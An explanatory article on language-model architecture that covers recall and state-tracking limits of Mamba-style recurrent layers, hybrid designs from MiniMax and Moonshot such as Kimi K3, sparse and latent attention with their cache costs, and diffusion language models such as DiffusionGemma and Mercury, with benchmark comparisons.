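Mamba-2 did better than the transformer on ordinary tasks but much worse when the answer had to come from a long text. In the phone-book test, the transformer was almost always right up to 4,096 tokens, but Mamba-2 became unreliable beyond about 1,000. In tests after a shorter training run, the wrong numbers often had several correct digits in the right places, so the model had kept an approximate version of the entry. The hybrid answered perfectly up to 5,500 tokens. A version trained further on long texts answered perfectly with phone books of more than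 150,000 tokens, so a few attention layers were enough to restore this kind of recall.

The MMLU scores suggest that some of the deficit came from too little training. After only 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29.2 and the transformer 46.3. When Waleffe and colleagues scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, the figures were 38.2 and 39.2. Mamba-2 had about as much knowledge as the transformer but had trouble matching an answer to its letter. Longer training removed most of that gap but did not fix Mamba-2's weakness on the phone book task.

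The version of the hybrid extended to 32,000 tokens scored 41.9, compared with 48.2 for the transformer, on a test that spreads the facts needed for one question over several documents among many irrelevant ones. Waleffe and colleagues suspected that the irrelevant documents confused the recurrent layers, perhaps because the additional training had joined unrelated texts. But the hybrid did better than the transformer when the irrelevant paragraphs came from the test's own collection.

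Lack of space can't explain the phone-book failures. The 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 has 56 layers of 128 heads, and each head has a state of 64 by 128 numbers, for a total of 58.7 million. A text of 1,000 tokens from its vocabulary of 256,000 contains at most about 18,000 bits, so the state has more than 3,000 numbers for every bit it would need to store.

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) looked for the cause in the same Nvidia model and in Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter code model. They named the person before showing the phone book, so the model had to remember only one number. Accuracy still declined as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy on long phone books. Mamba's step size, Δ, controls how strongly it writes a token to its state. When they artificially raised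 Δ at the ten digits of the right number, the model became almost perfect.

The problem is that Δ reflects a match too late. Mamba computes Δ from a token's own vector, and that vector took nearly ten layers to show clearly that an entry matched the name. Δ reflected the match only several layers after that, when some of the layers that matter for storing the number had already processed it. Yarden and colleagues think that either the usual training or the design of the gate could be responsible. An older result points to training. Jelassi and colleagues trained small Mamba models specifically on lookups with the key given first, and those models handled longer strings perfectly. No large Mamba-3 model was publicly available to test, so it is unclear whether the newest version has the same fault.

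A pure recurrent model can't recover what its state has lost by writing out its reasoning. Everything it writes after reading a text comes from that state, so the copying bound applies however long it reasons. A tool that searches the original text or feeds it to the model again avoids the bound, because the text is stored outside the model. This requires a second reading, and the model must be able to identify what to look for.

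### Following a series of swaps

Other tasks need very little memory but many steps in the right order. Suppose a text describes a long series of rearrangements of five cups in a row. The cups have only 120 possible orders, so 7 bits can store the current one, but the final order depends on all the moves and their sequence. Following such changes is called state tracking. A classic recurrent network can update its record after each move. Transformers and most state-space models process all the moves in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

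*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proved that S4 and Mamba, like transformers, can perform only computations in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can carry out on inputs of any length. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, none of these models can solve the tracking task at every input length. Such results also assume that the model computes with limited numerical precision.

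In the accompanying experiments, classic recurrent networks learned the task with one layer, while linear state-space models needed more layers as the sequences got longer. A model with a recurrent state can therefore still be poor at state tracking. The theorem doesn't rule out success on short sequences, where a deep model may have enough layers.

What a recurrent layer can track depends on the eigenvalues of its update. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. Mamba-2's eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1. Tracking parity requires an eigenvalue of −1, and rotations like Mamba-3's correspond to pairs of complex eigenvalues. Rotations can also count in longer cycles. For example, turning the state by a seventh of a circle each day keeps track of the day of the week. But rotations in one plane give the same result in any order, while the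 result of rearranging cups depends on the order of the moves.

The delta rule can handle order. The matrix I − βkkᵀ in its update has the eigenvalue 1 − β in the direction of the key, so it can only erase while β stays between 0 and 1. With β = 2 it is a reflection. For the key (1, −1)/√2 it is

I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

which exchanges two entries of the state. A single layer can therefore follow any series of swaps if each token describes one swap.

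A token that describes an arbitrary rearrangement of five cups may stand for up to four swaps. According to Siems and colleagues, one layer can handle such tokens if it applies the delta rule four times per token. Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can do it in four layers, and their own rotating version of Kimi Delta Attention in three. These are proofs that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Siems and colleagues also cite recent work showing that small errors can build up in the states of linear recurrent models over long sequences, because these models have little ability to correct them.

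Written reasoning helps much more with state tracking than with recall. The theorem covers models that must answer as soon as they finish reading the text. A model that writes down the new order after every move computes only one rearrangement at a time, which a fixed number of layers can do. The record is short, so even a pure recurrent model can keep it in memory. A model with access to tools could instead write a small program and run it. Both methods use extra tokens or time, and the model still has to copy each move correctly.

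### What limits remain in hybrids?

Attention layers solve the phone-book problem because it takes only one lookup. Some questions take two, and the second depends on the result of the first. Suppose a text lists many people's birthplaces, then everyone's father, and finally asks where Anna's father was born. An attention layer can find the father when the model reaches the question. The relevant birthplace can't be identified until then, and the recurrent layers that follow can't look back at the list of birthplaces.

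Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026), in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*, proved a lower bound for this task on a hybrid block with one full-attention layer and recurrent layers before and after it. For the block to answer correctly for every possible pair of lists with n entries, the product of three quantities must grow at least as fast as √n: the width of the vectors, the number of bits per number, and one more than the number of recurrent layers after the attention layer. Letting the recurrent layers read a fixed number of the attention layer's best matches doesn't remove the limit.

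The bound has little direct bearing on large models. For a block with vectors of 4,096 numbers, 16 bits per number and three recurrent layers after the attention layer, the product is 262,144. If the unknown constant in the bound were 1, the bound would matter only for lists of more than about 69 billion entries. Real hybrids also stack many blocks, and each attention layer allows another lookup. As with copying, though, trained models failed well before the theoretical limit. In Eitan and colleagues' synthetic tests, existing single-block hybrids struggled once a question needed two lookups. A new block that follows chains of matches through the KV cache was almost perfect on questions needing up to four lookups.

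The proof also applies only if the model answers immediately after the question. If the model first writes the father's name, the second lookup starts from that name, and the attention layer can perform it. Developers teach models to reason this way partly by fine-tuning them on chains of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers.

Fine-tuning can damage the attention layers that hybrids rely on for recall. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned four hybrids of 2 to 9 billion parameters on worked mathematical solutions, then tested whether the models could find a fact hidden in a long text. Developers had made these hybrids by converting trained transformers, which is much cheaper than training a hybrid from scratch. In the largest, HypeNet-9B, accuracy on one version of the test at 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%,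 while its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 17.6% to 39.8%. The 5-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell much less, from 93.4% to 83.6%, and every model stayed close to 100% on the easiest version of the test.

As a control, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned HypeNet-9B on ordinary instructions without chains of thought. Its score in the same test rose from 67.2% to 78.4%, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause. Their explanation is that each step of a worked solution depends mainly on the step before, so training on such text does little to reinforce attention to distant tokens, and the matrices that produce queries and keys come to favour nearby ones. In the mathematical version of this argument, they assume that each step depends only on the previous one. This is a strong simplification, since solutions often return to a definition or an early result. The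 mechanism could affect any attention layer, but it would matter more in a hybrid, which has few of them.

Restoring the query and key matrices from before fine-tuning, while keeping the other fine-tuned weights, recovered some of the lost recall without further training. HypeNet-9B's score rose only from 9.4% to 19.6% on that version of the test, but on a harder version it rose from 22.8% to 42.6%, compared with 52.0% before fine-tuning. Its mathematics score fell by about two points. The experiments tested converted hybrids of modest size, so they don't show whether large hybrids trained from scratch, such as Kimi K3, lose recall in the same way.

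## Have hybrid models already won commercial use?

Companies already sell hybrids with linear-attention layers, but these models have not displaced other designs. In Tan and colleagues' inventory of published models, 6 of the 25 classifiable releases from 2024 and 2025 have recurrent or linear-attention layers, as do 9 of the 27 from the first nine months of 2026. Six of those nine are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. They chose the releases by hand and did not weight them by use, so the counts don't measure how much customers use these models.

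Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, tried linear attention in large models and drew different conclusions from it.

### MiniMax gives up its hybrid

MiniMax built some of the earliest large hybrids. MiniMax-Text-01, from January 2025, and MiniMax-M1, from June, had seven layers of Lightning Attention for every layer of softmax attention. Lightning Attention is a form of linear attention that lacks the delta rule's corrections. In October 2025 the company released M2, which has 230 billion parameters and full softmax attention in all 62 layers.

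Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained the choice of full attention in a blog post titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* According to Sun, the earlier hybrid looked as good as full attention in small-scale trials and on the tests commonly used at the time, including MMLU and a set of long-document tasks. But at a larger scale, the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where an answer depends on several linked facts.

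The team then designed substitute tests for this weakness that needed less computation, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But Sun did not know whether those tests would still predict performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. Finding out would have taken a lot of computation, which efficient attention is supposed to save. He also thought the software for linear attention was immature, particularly for caching and low-precision arithmetic.

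Neither Sun nor MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), gives figures for the multi-hop deficit. So outsiders can't tell how large it was, or whether the update rule, the small share of attention layers or the training data caused it.

The figures that MiniMax did publish concern another kind of hybrid, which has no linear attention. It combines full attention with sliding-window attention, in which each token can draw only on a fixed number of the most recent tokens. These are the scores before fine-tuning:

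| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| HELMET (learning from examples in the prompt) | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, multiple queries, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, multiple queries, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
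| MTOB, translation into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB, translation from English | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The two designs do equally well on knowledge, mathematics and retrieval at 32,000 tokens, so a company that had run only the familiar short tests would have seen no difference. But sliding windows do much worse on retrieval at 128,000 tokens and on MTOB, a test in which a model translates a language it has to learn from material in the prompt.

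After fine-tuning, MiniMax compared the designs on tasks in which a model acts as an agent:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web research in Chinese) | 32.8 | 28.7 |
| GAIA-103 | 53.4 | 51.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
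| XBench-ds | 58.0 | 63.0 |

Full attention led on five of the seven, and its average was about two points higher. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. On GAIA-103, the difference was two questions out of 103. Results on general tests were also mixed. The designs tied at 86.7 on a mathematics competition, full attention led by 2.6 points on graduate-level science questions, and sliding windows led by 4.1 on following instructions. The experiment provides strong evidence that sliding windows harmed long-text retrieval, but weaker evidence that they harmed agent performance.

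MiniMax's experiment also tested a conversion, because it took a model already trained with full attention and continued its pre-training with sliding windows, in some configurations for trillions of tokens. According to Sun, it failed because the heads that look up distant text form early in pre-training, and later training can hardly change them. A model trained with windows from the beginning might not have this problem. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models of September 2026, has 60 sliding-window layers and only 10 with full attention.

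### Moonshot reaches the opposite conclusion

Moonshot published *Kimi Linear*, its paper on the 48-billion-parameter hybrid mentioned earlier, on October 30, 2025, the same month as Sun's post. Moonshot trained the hybrid with the same recipe as a version that had attention in every layer. It claims that the hybrid did better on every task it evaluated, across short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning, while using less memory and decoding faster. Moonshot called the design a drop-in replacement for full attention, whereas Sun thought that efficient attention "still has some way to go".

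Part of the explanation is that the two companies had tested different hybrids. Kimi Linear uses attention in one layer in four, compared with one in eight in MiniMax's earlier models, and Kimi Delta Attention can correct what it has stored. The update rule seems to matter. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a later hybrid, describes replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Scores rose by about 2 to 6 points in mathematics and by 5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This is useful support from a company other than Moonshot, but the experiments compare two kinds of linear layer, so they can't show that either is as good as full attention.

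The companies also had different aims. MiniMax was choosing the design of its main product, and in its experience, problems with hybrids appeared only at scale. Moonshot was reporting on a research model that uses 3 billion parameters for each token. Good results at small scale like this one had misled MiniMax before.

Moonshot's own products suggest that it saw this risk. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5*, the model card for a one-trillion-parameter model released after Kimi Linear, lists multi-head latent attention as the only attention mechanism. This method compresses the KV cache but still keeps an entry for every earlier token. So in late 2025, neither company's flagship had linear layers. The disagreement was mostly about whether a promising result would hold at a much larger scale.

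Moonshot tested this with Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3's model card lists 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use a gated version of multi-head latent attention. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* places the latent attention layers at every fourth layer up to layer 92, plus layer 93. That extra layer at the end makes the ratio slightly less than 3 to 1. K3 is a commercial product as well as an open-weight model. At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 for cached ones, and $15 per million output tokens.

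K3 scored 74.7 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, compared with 73.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to K3's model card. Moonshot concedes in its launch post that K3 is behind both models overall. Still, the AA-LCR scores make it hard to argue that linear layers must severely impair a large model on long texts.

They do not show that the hybrid is better than a full-attention model built with the same resources, because Moonshot has not published a full-attention version of K3 for comparison. Moonshot also claims in its launch post that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computation as Kimi K2. That figure covers all the changes between the two models, including a new mixture-of-experts design, new connections between layers and different training data, so nobody outside Moonshot can say how much of the gain comes from linear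 attention.

### How the transformer became cheaper

Kimi Linear's baseline already used a compressed key-value (KV) cache. M2 used grouped-query attention, in which 48 query heads share 8 key-value heads, so its cache is one sixth the size it would be if each query head had its own. Linear attention has to improve on these more efficient transformers to be worth using.

Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, saves more. Instead of storing keys and values, the layer multiplies each token's vector x by a learned matrix that shrinks it to a short vector c, called a latent:

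c = W x, k = A c, v = B c

Each head has its own A and B, so the heads can still have different keys and values. Only c goes into the cache. The layer does not even need to rebuild the keys, because

q·(A c) = (Aᵀ q)·c

so it can transform the query once and compare it with the stored latents directly. In the same way, it can take the weighted sum of the latents first and multiply the result by B.

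In a layer with 96 heads of 128 numbers each, ordinary attention would store 2 × 96 × 128 = 24,576 numbers for every token. Grouped-query attention with 8 key-value heads would store 2,048. DeepSeek-V3's version of latent attention stores 576, of which 512 are the latent and 64 encode position.

The cache still grows with the text, and at every step the layer must compare its query with every earlier token. Sparse attention reduces the work of comparing. In DeepSeek's version, which appeared in its V3.2 model in 2025, a small network called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and the main attention then uses only the highest-scoring tokens.

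MiniMax took this route when it moved away from full attention again. M3, from June 2026, has 3 layers of full attention and 57 of sparse attention. As Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, explain, each sparse layer works as follows:

1. It divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. For each group of query heads that share keys and values, a small index query scores every earlier token.
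3. The highest score of any token in a block becomes the score of the block.
4. The layer selects 16 blocks for each group, always including the block that contains the current token.
5. Ordinary softmax attention then runs over those blocks, which contain at most 2,048 tokens.

Picking the top 16 is an all-or-nothing choice, so the usual training signal can't pass through it to the indexer. Lai and colleagues therefore train the indexer separately to imitate the main attention's weights on the selected tokens. At the start of training, the model runs full attention while the indexer learns, because an untrained indexer would select blocks almost at random.

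For a text of N tokens, they count 2HdN² operations for full attention, where H is the number of query heads and d is the size of each. Sparse attention takes

G·dᵢ·N² + 4HdN × 2,048

where G is the number of groups and dᵢ is the size of an index query. The first term is the indexer's work and the second is the main attention's. Suppose the layer has 64 query heads in 4 groups and all sizes are 128. At 1,048,576 tokens, full attention then takes 28.4 times as many operations, which is the reduction that Lai and colleagues report. Nearly 90% of the remaining work belongs to the indexer, and this part still grows with the square of the length. With these dimensions, the reduction could never exceed 32 times, however long the text.

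Measured speed-ups are smaller. On Nvidia H800 chips at a million tokens, Lai and colleagues report that the sparse version processed prompts 14.2 times as fast as grouped-query attention and decoded 7.6 times as fast. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face's site, says that a diagram posted by a MiniMax manager in May showed 9.7 times for prompts and 15.6 times for decoding. The difference suggests that such figures depend heavily on the set-up. Lai and colleagues also say that a 109-billion-parameter model with sparse attention performed on a par with one that used grouped-query attention after both had trained on 3 trillion tokens.

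Sparse attention dealt with several of the objections that had led MiniMax back to full attention. It can use much of the existing software, and developers can convert a trained full-attention model to it with little loss, according to Lai and colleagues. A sparse layer can also select tokens that have left a sliding-window layer's window or that a recurrent layer may have overwritten. It can fail if the indexer gives the wrong score. Its main disadvantage is that the whole cache has to stay in memory, since the next step might need any block.

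DeepSeek V4, from June 2026, also shrinks the cache, but without linear-attention layers. Its layers merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into compressed entries and keep uncompressed ones for recent text. Some layers use only some of the compressed entries, while others compress more heavily and use all of them.

### What a 3-to-1 ratio saves

The main advantage of linear layers over sparse attention is therefore memory. The 32-layer Llama model from the first section needs 128 KiB of cache per token. If linear attention replaces three of every four attention layers, the 8 remaining attention layers need 32 KiB per token. If the 24 linear layers have 32 heads each, with a state of 128 by 128 numbers per head at 4 bytes per number, the states take 24 × 32 × 128 × 128 × 4 bytes, or 48 MiB, at any context length.

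| Tokens in the text | Attention in every layer | 3-to-1 hybrid | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 256 MiB | 112 MiB | 56% |
| 8,192 | 1 GiB | 304 MiB | 70% |
| 131,072 | 16 GiB | 4.05 GiB | 75% |
| 1,048,576 | 128 GiB | 32.05 GiB | 75% |

The saving levels off at 75%, far less than the 99.8% a pure recurrent model would save at 131,072 tokens. It still matters commercially, because the 80 GB chip that had room for three conversations of this length could hold fourteen.

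The calculation is less favourable when the alternative is latent attention. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head of a Kimi Delta Attention layer in K3 has a state of 128 by 128 numbers. With 96 heads in each of 69 layers and 4 bytes per number, the states take up 414 MiB per conversation.

Moonshot's model card does not give the size of K3's latents. If they have 512 numbers of 2 bytes each, an attention layer stores 1 KiB per token. That is the size of DeepSeek-V3's latents without the part for position, which K3 does not need because it has no position encoding. At a million tokens, K3 would then need about 24.4 GiB, 74% less than the 93 GiB needed by a model with latent attention in all 93 layers. But K3's 69 linear layers need a fixed 414 MiB for their states and save only 69 KiB per token, so K3 would use less memory only when the text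 is longer than about 6,100 tokens. In a conversation of 2,048 tokens, K3 would need 462 MiB and the all-attention model only 186 MiB.

Compressing the transformer's cache has thus moved the break-even point from a few hundred tokens to several thousand. Sun also put the theoretical break-even point at a few thousand tokens. A coding agent's context is usually still longer than that, but many ordinary chats are shorter.

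On very long texts, the attention layers that a hybrid keeps account for most of its remaining computation and memory use. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, reduced the work in these layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the model, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4, 2026, keeps the 69 linear layers and replaces the other 24 with a gated form of DeepSeek's sparse attention. In those 24 layers, an indexer selects up to 2,048 positions for each query, about 0.2% of a million-token text. The model keeps the other positions in memory for later queries, so the change reduces arithmetic and memory traffic but not storage.

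K3.1 Pro's main attention does not use the whole text in any layer. So by November 2026, Moonshot and MiniMax had both adopted sparse attention in their newest large models, but they still disagreed about whether most layers should keep a fixed-size memory instead of a full cache.

### Which models use which layers?

The table shows some of the main open-weight models of 2025 and 2026. The layer types come from Tan and colleagues, except those of K3.1 Pro and AliceAI.

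| Model | Release | Linear or recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 | January and June 2025 | Lightning Attention, 7 parts | Full, 1 part |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | Gated DeltaNet, 3 parts | Full, 1 part |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | Mamba | Full |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Gated DeltaNet, 3 parts | Full, 1 part |
| DeepSeek V4 | June 2026 | None | Compressed, partly sparse |
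| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | None | 3 full, 57 sparse |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 full, with latent compression |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | Gated DeltaNet, 3 parts | Full, 1 part |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Gated DeltaNet, 3 parts | Sparse, 1 part |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 sparse |
| K2-Horizon | September 2026 | None | Full in every layer |
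| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 | None | 60 sliding-window, 10 full |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 sparse |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | November 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention, 3 parts | Full, 1 part |

Nemotron 3, from Nvidia, also has layers with only a feed-forward part. Other companies had combined Mamba with attention before Nemotron 3. Jamba, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in 2024, has seven Mamba layers per attention layer. IBM's Granite 4 hybrids have nine Mamba-2 layers per attention layer. Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side within every layer.

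Most of the recent large hybrids in the table use a ratio of about 3 to 1. Alibaba has kept it from Qwen3-Next through Qwen3.8, which suggests the design was good enough to build on but doesn't show that 3 to 1 is the best ratio. Kimi Delta Attention has also spread beyond Moonshot to the Chinese company Z.ai, which uses it in GLM-5.3-Flash. But Z.ai's larger GLM-5.3, also from August 2026, uses sparse attention throughout and has no linear layers. Tan and colleagues conclude that attention designs are diversifying. They also caution that a model's rank can't be credited to its attention mechanism, since the models also differ in size, training data and much else.

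Anyone can inspect the layers of all these models because their weights are published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the layer composition of their leading closed models, so nobody outside those companies can say whether hybrids have won the most valuable part of the market. Low prices or long context windows don't prove that a closed model is a hybrid, because compressed caches and sparse attention could also explain them. The nearest public evidence is OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, open-weight models that combine sliding-window layers with full attention and have no linear-attention layers. The companies' closed models may use a different design.

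## Can text be generated other than one token after another?

Hybrids such as Kimi K3 change how a model draws on earlier text, but they still write one token per pass through the network. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens per pass. The idea comes from image generators, which learn to remove noise from pictures and then turn pure noise into a new picture in small steps. A word has no slightly noisier version, so the usual method for text hides tokens instead of adding noise.

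### Learning to fill gaps

Kuleshov, whose group at Cornell helped develop this method, is also a senior contributor to Mercury, a commercial diffusion model. As Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) explain in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, training by masked diffusion takes each text x through these steps:

1. Draw a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask symbol with probability t, independently of the others.
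3. Let the network predict the original token at every masked position from the visible tokens on both sides.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss.

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) gives the loss for LLaDA, the best-known open model of this kind, in a form equivalent to

L = −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | partly masked text)

where the sum covers only the masked positions, and training averages L over many texts and masking rates. At t = 0.1, a text of 100 tokens has about 10 masks, and each counts ten times. At t = 0.9 it has about 90, and each counts 1.1 times. The factor 1/t therefore gives light and heavy masking about the same number of weighted predictions. The average of L is also an upper bound on −log p(x), the quantity that autoregressive training minimises, so researchers can roughly compare the two kinds of model on how well they predict text.

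To write an answer, the model starts with the prompt followed by a row of masks. Each pass yields a probability distribution for every mask. A sampler keeps some of the predictions, usually the most confident, and leaves the other positions masked for the next pass. If it keeps 8 tokens per pass, an answer of 256 tokens takes 32 passes instead of 256.

This procedure doesn't require a transformer, and Kuleshov and colleagues mention a version for DNA that uses a state-space model. But LLaDA, Mercury and Google's DiffusionGemma all use transformers.

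### Why words chosen together can clash

Suppose a sentence has a two-word gap in which "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. A perfectly trained network gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. If the sampler draws both words in one pass, it draws them independently, so "New York", "Los Angeles", "New Angeles" and "Los York" each come up a quarter of the time. Half the results therefore mix the two names. With ten such gaps, only one text in 1,024 would have no mixed names.

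Better training can't fix this, because the probabilities for each position are already correct. A second pass solves the problem, because the network predicts "York" with near certainty once "New" is in place. But that takes two passes for two words, which is no better than autoregressive generation.

Samplers limit the damage by accepting several tokens at once only where the network is almost certain. DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model from June 2026, measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and about 0.69 for a coin toss. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), its sampler accepts tokens in order from most to least certain until their total entropy exceeds 0.1. In the city example, it accepts one word and leaves the other for the next pass. If the network instead gave one token a 99.9% probability at every position and a single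 alternative the remaining 0.1%, each entropy would be about 0.008 and the sampler would accept 13 tokens at once. Predictable text is therefore much faster to generate. Google DeepMind shows examples of data extraction and code repair that took two or three passes.

More passes improve the text but reduce the speed gain. After its first stage of training, DiffusionGemma kept improving up to 192 passes for a block of 256 tokens, which is close to one token per pass. When limited to 48 passes, it often got stuck repeating the same words. A second stage rewarded good answers and trained the model to reach them in fewer passes. This raised the average from 5 to almost 20 tokens per pass and added 10 points to the model's combined score on a science test and a programming test. It did so partly by making the model's predictions more certain. A model that always chose "New York" would never write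 "New Angeles", but its output would presumably be less varied.

### Two-way attention and the cache

A KV cache works only if the keys and values of earlier tokens stay fixed. In masked diffusion, every position can attend to every other, so filling one gap changes the keys and values throughout the text in every layer after the first. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), the paper that introduced LLaDA, therefore calls the model incompatible with KV caching. To write a 256-token answer to a 1,024-token prompt in 32 passes, the network must process 1,280 × 32 = 40,960 positions, compared with about 1,280 for an autoregressive model with a cache.

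Block-wise generation recovers most of this loss. The model fills one block by diffusion, stores its keys and values, and moves on to the next. In the example, it processes the prompt once, the block 32 times, and the finished block once more to store it, a total of 9,472 positions. Blocks also let the answer end at any length, whereas plain masked diffusion must fix the length in advance. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 16 tokens for Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for LLaDA and 256 for DiffusionGemma.

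These models are still autoregressive from block to block, and they can't change a block once they have finished it. However, *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that works on several unfinished blocks at once and accepts up to about 78% more tokens per pass, with equal or better accuracy.

### LLaDA, Mercury and Google's models

LLaDA, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, appeared in February 2025 in versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger version was about as accurate as Llama 3 8B on 15 standard tasks, according to *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025). But *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which introduces a successor of the same size, reports that LLaDA performed worse than Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. In December 2025, Bie, Cao and colleagues at the Chinese company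 Ant Group and several universities extended the approach to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*.

The start-up Inception launched its first commercial model, Mercury Coder, in February 2025. *Mercury* cites tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which the Mini version wrote 1,109 tokens a second and the Small version 737 on Nvidia H100 chips. The Decoder's *Inception Labs introduces its Mercury Series of diffusion-based LLMs* reports that Mercury Coder performed similarly on programming tasks to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, two small models of the time.

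Google showed Gemini Diffusion in May 2025 as an experimental demo with a waiting list. The Decoder gives its speed as 1,479 tokens a second, excluding overhead. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* reports that the model solved 30.9% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 28.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Neither Google nor Inception disclosed the sizes of these models.

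DiffusionGemma is better documented. It has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. Google made it by fine-tuning Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, on less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original. Converting an existing model saves a lot of computation. Kuleshov and colleagues cite estimates that diffusion training needs 16 times as much computation as autoregressive training to predict text equally well, though they add that later work has improved on this.

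Google DeepMind compared several models with reasoning switched on where they offer it:

| Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 | LLaDA 2.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 80.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 | 68.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 39.4 |
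| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 | 375 |

The speeds come from different hardware. Google ran its own models on one H100 chip and LLaDA on eight newer B200 chips, and timed Mercury 2 over the internet. Gemma 4's speed is 303 with a small additional model that drafts tokens for the main one to check, and 204 without it.

DiffusionGemma can write by diffusion or one token at a time with the same parameters, which makes the loss in quality from diffusion easy to see. It scored 15 points lower on AIME when using diffusion, but only 2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Part of the gap may come from shorter reasoning, since its answers averaged about 4,000 tokens by diffusion and 5,200 one token at a time. Google DeepMind also attributes the model's deficit relative to Gemma 4 to the short conversion and the emphasis on speed, so these results don't show how good a model trained for diffusion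 from the start could be. Mercury 2's scores suggest that diffusion models can do much better on mathematics.

### Newer versions and outside tests

Inception has released three more models in 2026, and claims a speed of about 1,000 to 1,100 tokens a second for each. Mercury 2, from February, added reasoning. Mercury 2.5 followed in September, and Mercury 3 in October. According to iXBT Live's *Inception представила Mercury 3*, the newest model is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury and accepts a million tokens of context. Inception says it beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 in some tests, but these are its own results.

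Outside measurements of the earlier versions are less flattering. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Inception's chief executive, Ermon, claims 1,107 tokens a second and a 40% increase in intelligence over Mercury 2. Artificial Analysis tracks the company's models on a page titled *Inception*. One edition of the page put Mercury 2.5 at 746 tokens a second and Mercury 2 at 794, with scores of 12 and 14 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Another edition gave speeds of 728 and 455 and scores of 12 and 11. Neither edition shows an improvement close to 40%, though Inception may have used a different measure. The large change in Mercury 2's speed between editions also shows that a single reading of an online service proves little.

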